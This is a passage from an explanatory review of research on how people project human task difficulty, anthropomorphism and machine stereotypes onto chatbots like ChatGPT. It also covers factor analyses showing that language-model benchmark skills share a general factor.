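Dreyfuss and Raux offer another possible explanation for this result. Every participant was predicting performance on a hard question, and hard questions are more like each other than like easy ones. A person who ignored general ability and assumed only that ChatGPT would do equally well on similar questions would also predict better performance after seeing it succeed on a hard question than on an easy one. The result for successes therefore doesn't show which kind of reasoning participants used.

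The effect is smaller for failures, but more revealing. Participants predicting whether ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly lost more confidence after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail another hard one. This makes sense if they took the easy failure as a sign of low ability. If they had reasoned from similarity, the hard failure should have lowered their confidence more.

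Asking people to predict how ChatGPT would do on easy questions would have tested this further. According to the registered plan, the researchers left these questions out because people already gave ChatGPT more than a 90% chance of answering them correctly, so seeing it succeed could hardly raise that estimate, and because more groups would have meant fewer people in each.

One weakness is that, among participants predicting ChatGPT's performance, those who had seen it fail were more likely to get a comprehension question wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux dropped the participants who got it wrong and recruited others. If some of those dropped had found the failure hard to believe, the remaining participants may have been unusually willing to learn from it.

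### Why projection may be stronger than the slopes suggest

A task's difficulty for humans had about half as much influence on beliefs about ChatGPT as on beliefs about people. This slope depends on how able people think the solver is, as well as on how much they project, so the ratio alone doesn't show that λ is around 0.5.

For example, moving from the easy task to the hard one cuts the strong solver's chance of success by 25 points, from 95% to 70%, and the weak solver's by 60 points, from 80% to 20%. The slope is less than half as steep for the strong solver, even though the tasks are the same. Since participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than the average person, the slope of their beliefs about it would have been flatter even if they had fully projected human difficulty onto it.

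To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about the person they were predicting. The slope for this group was −0.35, close to the −0.32 for ChatGPT. So people's beliefs about ChatGPT resembled other participants' beliefs about a person who is very good at mathematics.

This check is limited because it uses only 245 predictions and the researchers selected these participants for their high average belief. Nobody can average close to 90% while giving many questions a 30% chance, so their slope was bound to be fairly flat. A second check compared people with similar beliefs about the hardest fifth of the questions and again found similar slopes. But most people in both groups were confident about the easiest questions, so matching them on the hardest ones left little room for their slopes to differ.

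Another reason to doubt a λ of 0.5 is that the formula puts the rest of the weight on the questions' actual difficulty for the AI. People with a λ of 0.5 would therefore know a fair amount about which questions ChatGPT found hard, and participants knew almost nothing about that. Either they projected nearly fully onto a solver they considered very able, or some of them did something the formula leaves out, such as assuming that a computer can do any school mathematics. Of the individual predictions about ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, although only 3% of participants gave that answer every time. The average slope could therefore combine strong projection on some questions with none on others.

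### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

If people judge an AI system as they would a person, errors on easy tasks should make them less willing to use it than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports a test of this with 577 American adults. They watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, some simple and some complicated, from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complicated diagrams.

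Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and if a participant's bid was at least that high, they paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy was therefore to bid what the chance was worth to them. A person who only cares about the expected payoff and sees a 50% chance of success should bid 25 cents.

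Seeing more errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But whether the tool had gotten easy or hard diagrams wrong made little difference. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.161), and it didn't grow with more errors.

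This is evidence against the idea that people are especially put off by mistakes no person would make, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. The estimated difference was about 1 cent with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could be as large as 3 cents, roughly the effect of seeing two more errors. The bids also reflected how well participants thought they could write the instructions, which has nothing to do with the tool's ability.

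The errors did affect what people said they expected. Before and after the experiment, participants answered questions about how useful they find AI, such as whether it increases their productivity. Errors on easy diagrams led to less favorable changes than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). But the questions were about AI in general, not this tool, and the p-value is for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. So the results for what people said and what they bid are both rather uncertain, and so is the contrast between them.

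The finding about bids contradicts the ability model less than it seems to. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant one answer, whereas participants in the diagram experiment saw the tool's whole record. If the tool failed only on easy diagrams, they also saw that it had succeeded on all the hard ones. Those successes are evidence of high ability, which can offset the evidence of low ability from the failures.

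The strong and weak solvers illustrate this. A strong solver fails the easy task and succeeds at the hard one with probability 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and a weak solver does so with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.040, so a solver with this record has a 47% chance of being strong. If the solver succeeds at the easy task and fails the hard one, the probabilities are 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.640, and the chance falls to 31%. The less human record is therefore better evidence that the solver is strong. In the basic logistic model, where tasks differ only in difficulty, all that matters is how many the solver gets right, so someone who fully projected would have no reason to bid less after errors on easy diagrams.

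They would have reason to be surprised, though, because in the example a solver fails the easy task and succeeds at the hard one only about 4% of the time, compared with 46% for the reverse. This was why the researchers in the diagram experiment had expected lower bids. They thought errors on easy tasks would leave people less sure of what the tool could do, and that people would pay less for an unpredictable tool.

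To explain why this didn't happen, they distinguish alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well the pattern of a tool's abilities matches what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are right needs to see fewer examples. But people can also reach clarity through experience, or because the pattern is obvious. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation.

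In the diagram experiment, "fails on the simple ones" was about as easy to notice as "fails on the complicated ones", so the two patterns were probably about equally clear, though only one matched people's expectations. If people's willingness to use a tool depends on how clear the pattern is, rather than on whether it matches their expectations, we should expect similar bids. In terms of the earlier formula, seeing ten examples reduces σ_s, which lowers λ, so people need to rely less on human difficulty.

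The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results and haven't tested it. They suggest making the pattern hard to spot, for example by having the tool fail when a label contains unusual characters, or at random. They expect these failures to put people off more than errors on easy tasks do.

Another result fits the idea that people project when they know little. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. Participants who read or watched such material more regularly did not. This finding needs repeating because it was exploratory and came from dozens of comparisons, though it survived a statistical correction for their number.

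An earlier experiment may seem to be stronger evidence that people penalize errors more when the task is easy. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) showed people 30 sentences written by shoppers, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. Three of the five groups saw the same ten easy sentences, ten difficult ones and ten that were practically impossible to sort, such as one that only mentioned buying "a new cheap one". Each of these groups saw 22 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, an accuracy of 73%. The groups differed only in which sentences were labelled wrongly.

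| Where the 8 errors were | Labels participants agreed with | Accuracy participants estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

Papenmeier and colleagues first measured how difficult each sentence was by how often people chose the correct label. Other participants who then saw errors on easy sentences thought the sorting was less accurate. Participants weren't told which sentences were easy, or that a machine had supposedly done the sorting.

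The most likely explanation is that people missed many of the errors on the harder sentences. Several participants said they accepted the label when they were unsure. In the group with errors on easy sentences, participants' estimates of accuracy nearly matched the share of labels they had agreed with, so there is no sign that they gave these errors extra weight. In the other groups, the estimates were lower than the share agreed with, perhaps because people remembered their doubts. The experiment shows that errors on easy tasks are easier to notice, which matters for anyone checking a model's work, but it provides little evidence about whether people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI.

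### Is it a mistake before there is any evidence?

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error. A typical user doesn't know how a chatbot works or how closely a task resembles the text it learned from. They do know about human performance, so it may be a reasonable place to start. In the researchers' formula, someone with no information about the AI should have a λ of 1.

That argument depends on its starting assumption, because the formula gives sensible results only if AI difficulty tends to be close to human difficulty and people know roughly how much the two differ. Someone who overestimates how closely they match has too small a σ_H, and will project too much even if they combine their information perfectly.

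Whether questions that were hard for people were also hard for the chatbot depended on the chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux gave the same 414 questions to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. GPT-4's success rate started at about 98% on the easiest questions and fell by about 0.1 percentage points per point of human difficulty. Bard's started at about 74% and fell by about 0.3 percentage points, almost exactly the slope that participants had expected of ChatGPT. If they had held the same beliefs about Bard, they would have overestimated its success rate by about 15 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

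The same expectation could therefore be badly wrong about one chatbot and nearly right about another released the same year. A user who couldn't tell whether a system was more like ChatGPT or Bard would do best to expect a slope between theirs, around −0.2. By that standard, participants relied too much on human difficulty, but expecting no relationship between human difficulty and the chatbot's performance would have been even further off. These slopes describe three chatbots from 2023 on school mathematics, and current models may differ.

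Projection also lets people learn from very few examples. Users who assume a single scale of ability can use one answer to update their expectations for every task. Users who treated every task separately would never draw a false conclusion from one to another, but they would have to see the model attempt each kind of task before knowing whether to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this as a tradeoff between having wrong beliefs about the AI and learning slowly. Which is worse depends on how closely the AI's performance follows human difficulty.

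People have less reason to project human difficulty onto an AI once they have evidence about that particular system. If they were projecting only because they lacked such evidence, they should rely on human difficulty less as they watch the AI work. Some people do seem to learn this way, but in a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux on delegating problems, others were still giving the AI easy problems after 60 rounds of feedback, even though people did better on them.

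## Separating human-likeness from other reasons for the expectation

Someone who expects a model that can do calculus to count letters correctly may think that computers are good at counting, rather than that the model has human-like skills. The reason matters to anyone who wants to correct the expectation, because telling people that a chatbot isn't human is unlikely to help if they trust its counting because it's a computer.

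The belief slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux measured could reflect a mixture of people projecting human abilities onto the model and simple faith in computers, so they don't settle which one explains the expectation.

### Four explanations and what they predict

A user may anthropomorphize the model, meaning they attribute human characteristics to it. They will then expect it to have a person's mix of skills, including letter counting.

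The model is also a computer, and a user who thinks of it as one would expect it to count perfectly whether or not they had seen it do calculus.

Or the user may assume that anything that writes as well as the model does must be able to think, and therefore to count.

One good impression may also influence how people judge everything else, which psychologists call a halo effect. A user impressed by the model's calculus would then expect more of it at every task, related or not.

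Here is what each explanation predicts for four kinds of task.

| What the user is going by | Arithmetic | Counting letters | Empathy | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It seems like a person | Good on short sums, poor on long ones | Very good | Good | Very good |
| It is a computer | Nearly perfect at any length | Nearly perfect | Poor | Poor |
| It writes fluently | Good | Good | Good | Good |
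| It made a good impression | Better than before | Better than before | Better than before | Better than before |

Every explanation predicts that people will expect a model to count letters well, so the standard example doesn't help distinguish between them. Long multiplication and common sense are more useful. Hardly anyone can multiply two 12-digit numbers in their head, but everyone knows that a cup has to be the right way up before you pour tea into it, so people who expect human-like skills should expect a model to struggle with the multiplication and know about the cup. People who think of a model as a computer should expect the opposite. Fluent writing and a good impression can both raise expectations for every task, but the effect of fluency depends on the quality of the writing, while the halo effect of a good impression depends on whether the user liked what they saw.

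### Thinking without feeling

Most of the relevant research concerns mind perception, which means judging that something can think, plan, feel or experience. When psychologists ask people to rate the minds of different beings and machines, the ratings tend to vary along two dimensions, one for thinking and planning and the other for sensations and emotions.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) call these dimensions intelligence and experience. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The ten related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59. The ten related to experience, such as fear, hope and happiness, averaged 12, so participants didn't see ChatGPT as a complete person.

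The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers, so following it barely improved their accuracy. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time.

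People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 10 points higher took its advice roughly 3 percentage points more often. Those who thought it more capable of experience, such as feeling emotions, took its advice less often, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.042). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general but didn't take its advice more often.

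These results count against the idea that people rely on a model because it seems human in every respect. They are consistent with a narrower version, in which people expect a model to think like a human but not to feel like one. The intelligence score can't distinguish this version from the computer explanation, because people also expect computers to have memory and knowledge, and none of the items concerned arithmetic or counting. A generally good opinion of ChatGPT could also explain the link between the intelligence score and advice-taking, since it would raise both. Participants never learned whether the advice was right, so they had little reason to revise such an opinion.

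People don't seem to treat ChatGPT as another machine, either. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, compared how 529 people rated ChatGPT, adults, infants, animals and robots. ChatGPT scored higher on thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not adults. It scored lower on experience than everything except robots. No living thing has this combination of more thought than an animal and less feeling than an infant, so participants can't have based their ratings on a familiar creature. They can't have based them entirely on robots either, although that depends on what kind of robot they pictured.

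### Making a model seem more human

To test whether seeming human raises people's expectations of a model, researchers have to vary how human it seems and measure whether those expectations change. Stone tried this with news stories that used either human or computational metaphors, and found no effect on people's ratings.

A stronger treatment did have an effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines that predict words, as tools, or as companions. The companion video likened talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language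 models were of 40 things.

| Type of capacity | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point. Overall ratings were still higher when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. So people who heard that a model had some human capacities inferred that it had others, which is close to what the person explanation predicts.

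But people who had watched the companion video didn't trust the model's output more. Their trust averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video. If the companion video had made people view the model more favorably overall, their trust should have risen along with their other ratings. The machine video hardly changed the ratings of mental capacities compared with no video, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines.

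In a follow-up experiment in August 2025, 604 people answered eight difficult two-choice questions after reading replies from a fictitious model called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos did not significantly change how often people agreed with Theta. The rate was 77% after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% with no video.

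The machine video did lower agreement when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched it agreed with Theta 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Chen and colleagues think the video may have made people more vigilant. Another possibility is that people are less forgiving of inconsistency in something they think of as a machine.

How the ratings grouped together may be more revealing than their averages. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier paper on the first experiment, Chen and colleagues sorted the 40 items into groups taken from research on how people see humans, animals, objects and robots. Those groups put doing computations with feeling pride and embarrassment, perhaps because humans are the only familiar beings that do all three. When the researchers later grouped the items by how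 people had rated language models, doing computations was grouped with knowing and remembering things, while having thoughts and holding beliefs were grouped with the emotional items.

People seem willing to say that a language model can reason without having thoughts. The comparison is rough, because the two schemes came from different people rating different things, but it suggests that people don't apply the whole human pattern to language models.

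Smaller cues can also make a difference. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults a simulated chatbot's answers to 20 questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them read aloud. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

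People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate, although the answers were the same. The choice of pronoun seems to have mattered less. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which reports an earlier version of the analysis with 1,530 people, found no overall effect of using "I".

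The voice result fits the idea that people expect more of a system that seems human, but a clear voice might simply have made a better impression. The measure of human-likeness also included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent", so a system that seemed more capable would have scored as more human. Since every question asked for information or advice, the experiment can't show whether the voice would have raised expectations of letter counting.

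The main limitation of this research is that it mostly measures whether people believe a model thinks or feels, not whether they believe its skills go together. Someone could rate ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 and still assume that its ability to do calculus doesn't predict its ability to count. The survey by Vafa and colleagues and the mathematics experiments tested what people infer from one answer about another, but the researchers didn't vary how human the model seemed. One exception is a delegation experiment in which researchers presented an AI to some participants as a "black box".

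### The belief that machines are precise

People seem to hold the beliefs that the computer explanation requires. Researchers use "machine heuristic" to mean the rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people, and so more trustworthy. *Machine heuristic* (2024) introduces a seven-item scale to measure how strongly someone relies on this rule, and six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

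*Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* attributes the belief to the idea that people need self-discipline to follow a rule consistently, while a machine does so automatically and has no will of its own to interfere. This describes a calculator well, but not a language model. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model turns the text it receives into probabilities for what comes next, and the product built around it selects from these. The same question can therefore get different answers.

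But many products let the model use other software, and even a simple program can count letters perfectly. So "computers can count" is a good reason to trust a model's counting only when the model uses such a program to do it.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* found nearly the whole pattern that the computer explanation predicts. Participants described AI as less prone to errors and unaffected by stress or tiredness, but lacking creativity, empathy and "gut feeling". Participants in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025) thought that AI had a perfect memory "because it's a machine", but that it took things at face value where people read between the lines. According to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people may prefer algorithms to human judgment for analysis and prediction,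 but they are reluctant to accept AI as a moral decision-maker because it seems to lack empathy and moral understanding.

These comments are mostly about AI in general, and people may think differently about the systems they talk to. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 89% of participants said they had encountered an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent. When participants described what made or would make an agent seem that way, 27% mentioned expressing empathy, but only 9.5% mentioned the agent expressing emotions of its own. People can evidently think a chatbot is good at comforting someone without believing it feels anything, so ChatGPT's average of 12 out of 100 for experience doesn't mean people expect it to fail at tasks that call for empathy.

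Interviews reported in *When the source is a bot* also suggest that the belief in machines doesn't fully explain the expectation. A dozen participants gave this kind of reason for trusting Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. One of them said, "This technology knows everything." Nobody gave such a reason for trusting Google's search results, even though a search engine is also a machine. One difference is that the chatbot writes the answer itself, in full sentences.

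### Taking fluent language for thought

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) describe the "good at language → good at thought" fallacy, the assumption that anything able to produce long stretches of coherent text must also have rich knowledge and reasoning abilities. People make this mistake naturally because what someone says in conversation usually reflects what they know and how they reason. They made it even with ELIZA, a very basic dialogue program from the 1960s.

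Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They add that knowing you are talking to a computer may not prevent it.

Mahowald and colleagues also describe a companion fallacy, "bad at thought → bad at language". Critics commit it when they see a model reason badly and conclude that it must be a bad model of language. A user might commit it by refusing to let a model edit a letter because it had miscounted the paragraphs. This fallacy is the contrapositive of the original, so the two are logically equivalent. If good language guarantees good thought, then something that thinks badly can't be good at language. The converse, that anything good at thinking must be good at language, is a different claim.

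Part of the argument for separating language from thought comes from neuroscience. A network of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or make sense of computer programs. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, yet some can still solve arithmetic problems, play chess and reason about cause and effect.

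These patients can think well without being good at language, which disproves the converse of the fallacy. The fallacy itself is to infer good thinking from fluent language. Mahowald and colleagues' evidence against that inference comes from language models, which in 2024 wrote nearly perfect English but reasoned unevenly. Models reason much better now, but users still can't judge how well a particular model reasons by how well it writes.

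Healthy adults who speak fluently can nearly always count, which makes the fluency explanation hard to separate from the person explanation. Good writing may convince people directly that a model can think, or it may make the model seem like a person, which then leads to the other expectations. Mahowald and colleagues didn't test how often people commit the fallacy, and neither Chen's team nor Cohn's varied how well the system wrote.

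### One good impression

Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about an assistant from one task to unrelated ones. This looks like a halo effect, but it would also happen if people thought the assistant had a single level of ability, as they seem to think other people do.

Participants who were more inclined to trust automation in general also started with higher estimates of the system's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point measure of that trust.

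A bad impression of one AI system can carry over to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. In another experiment, people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general. They generalized more than people who saw a human behave harmfully. If people thought of each AI system as an individual person, they should have generalized about equally in both cases. People may instead judge AI systems partly as members of a single category.

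There is also some evidence against a halo that covers everything. In the follow-up experiment by Chen and colleagues, half of Theta's replies contradicted themselves. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated language models after working with Theta gave cognitive ratings about half a point lower than those who rated them before. Emotional ratings showed no such difference. But the drop in cognitive ratings wasn't significant across all four groups, and emotional ratings were already too low to fall much.

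### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary what each one depends on. For example, they could show people a solution to a calculus problem, tell them it is correct, and randomly attribute it to a stranger, a language model or an ordinary mathematics program. They could also randomly present it as polished prose, bare symbols, or chatty prose with typos and second thoughts. A control group would learn only who or what the solver is.

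Everyone then estimates the solver's chance of success, without any outside help, at five tasks:

- multiplying two 12-digit numbers
- counting how often a letter appears in a long paragraph
- answering a common-sense question about everyday objects
- writing a message that a grieving friend finds comforting
- naming the composer of an obscure piece of music

The paragraph has to be long because people would already be almost certain that the solver could count the letters in a short word, so the calculus could raise their estimates only slightly.

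If the model seems like a person, estimates for it should resemble those for the stranger, high for common sense and very low for long multiplication. If people think of it as a computer, they should give estimates like those for the mathematics program, and the control group should already expect excellent multiplication and counting. A halo effect should raise estimates for naming the composer about as much as estimates for counting.

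The typos help separate fluency from human-likeness because they make the writing worse but arguably more human. If people judge by fluency, polished prose should produce the highest estimates. If fluency matters only because it makes the model seem human, the chatty version should produce estimates at least as high. The researchers could also show some people a wrong solution in polished prose and tell them it is wrong. A halo effect should then disappear, while people who judge by fluency should still expect a lot from the model.

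If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. With about 117 in each, as in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, it could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

Researchers would also need to look at each participant's answers together, because averages could hide what individuals believe. Lin notes that the same person can hold both informal and technical ideas about language models, and might think of a model as a computer when it adds up an invoice and as a person when it gives advice. If half the participants thought of the model as a person and half as a computer, the average estimates would be middling for both multiplication and common sense, even though no participant expected middling ability at either.

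## Checking whether skills go together in models as they do in people

The expectation that language models have human-like skills could be right, whatever its cause. Researchers have thoroughly tested one part of it, the correlation claim, which for models means that those better at one task tend to be better at others. They test it much as Spearman did for people, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

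### From a table of scores to a general factor

The method, factor analysis, starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Three imaginary models and two benchmarks are enough to show the first steps.

| | Calculus | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 60% | 10% |
| Middle model | 75% | 25% |
| Strongest model | 90% | 40% |

Researchers first put every column on the same scale by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. The calculus scores average 75 and the counting scores average 25, both with a standard deviation of 15, so the scores in each column become −1, 0 and 1.

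Then they correlate every pair of columns. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and there are N models, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is

r_jk = Σ z_ij · z_ik / (N − 1)

where the sum runs over the models. In the example this is (1 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1, the highest value possible.

With more benchmarks, researchers look for the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first principal component, and if all its weights are positive, it serves as a general factor. Its share of the variation depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If there are K benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, the share is

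(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If twelve tests all correlated with each other at 0.5, roughly as human mental tests do, the first principal component would explain 54% of the variance in scores. If they correlated at 0.73, it would explain 75%.

Principal component analysis summarizes all the variation in the scores, including noise and variation specific to single tests, while factor analysis models only the variation the tests share. The two methods usually lead to the same conclusion about whether one dimension dominates, but their percentages of variation explained aren't exactly comparable.

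The last step is deciding how many dimensions to keep. Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers generate many random tables of the same shape and keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in nearly all of them. Zhu (2026) did this in *One Capability or Many?* with scores on 12 benchmarks from July 2026. The first component accounted for as much variation as 9.5 average benchmarks, while the first component of the random tables rarely exceeded 1.8. The second accounted for 0.9, below the random tables' threshold of 1.6, so by this rule there was only one dimension.

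### The evidence that model skills go together

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 tests of mathematics, reading comprehension, common sense and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the models' scores, while the researchers put the usual figure for people at 40–50%.

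Some of that difference comes from the tests. They typically had about 300 questions, and models don't get tired, so the scores contained little noise to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests involved spatial reasoning, and a narrower set of tests usually correlates more strongly. The researchers also dropped some questions that higher-scoring models were no more likely to get right, which would tend to raise the correlations. Still, even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

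Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that resembled the one found in people, but the narrower abilities didn't match. They had expected four from a leading theory of human intelligence: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. Their statistical model with these four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. A model with the general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better.

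Later studies found an equally strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for 79%, and the average correlation was also 0.79. Both studies used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions, so they don't confirm the result independently. Zhu also counted some models more than once, at different reasoning lengths, but the general factor was stronger when each model counted only once.

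Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

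This agreement led Epoch AI to create the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses 39 benchmarks into one number per model, much like the simple picture of ability described earlier. On its arbitrary scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the benchmark scores predicted from a model's index number are close to its actual scores.

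The expectation that skills go together therefore seems to fit models better than it fits people. For example, a model that beats another at coding usually beats it at mathematics too.

### One skill or several

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

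The models in that study dated from 2020 to early 2023, when developers were starting to train models to follow instructions. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it improved one skill while weakening another, which a single general ability can't explain. But a sample of 29 language models is very small for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

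Burnell found three factors, but *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight skills, ranging from following instructions to reasoning in particular subjects. The count depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and on their rule for when to stop adding factors. Several factors can exist alongside a general one. In people, psychologists recognize about 16 broad abilities beneath the general factor. Burnell's three factors were positively correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51.

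Factors beyond the first can contain useful information even when the usual rule supports only one. In one such case, Zhu took four benchmarks designed to resemble paid professional work and predicted models' scores on each from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. This improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall. So models probably do have individual strengths, but these are small compared with the general differences between models.

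Epoch AI found a possible example of such a strength. In its data, the first component explained about half the variance, which is within the range for people. The second component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at long computer tasks from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

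A dimension that lines up with a company suggests that developers choose to improve some of these skills. Epoch AI describes two reasons scores might rise together. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately.

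Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but users could infer less from them in the contingent world. Suppose someone wants a model to sort the records of a small local archive, a job no developer had in mind. The model's success at coding and mathematics would be a good reason to expect it to do this job too in the deep world, but hardly any reason in the contingent one. The obvious way to tell the worlds apart is to test models on tasks they weren't trained for, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks qualify.

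### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has passed its peak. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived in that last period.

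Four models are too few to show this. By a rough calculation, random scores for four models on four tests would put about 60% of the variation on the first component, so 64% could easily be chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor. The comparison between the two earlier periods is somewhat better, since the drop is similar, from 92% to 77%, when a fifth benchmark is included, but each period has only seven models. Zhu's 79% from July 2026 came from many more models and benchmarks and shows no sign of a collapse, although Zhu's and Krakauer's results are hard to compare because they use different benchmarks.

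After Krakauer also removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer took this as evidence that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees negative correlations here. All five benchmarks had almost the same weight in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25.

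The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with writing code (0.53). Most people wouldn't guess this grouping, since it separates two kinds of mathematics.

### How release dates and shared training data inflate the correlations

If a school gave the same vocabulary and running tests to all its pupils from age 5 to age 15, the scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better at both, whether or not the two skills were related. Release date has the same effect on models. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, so scores on benchmarks that cover a long period will tend to correlate.

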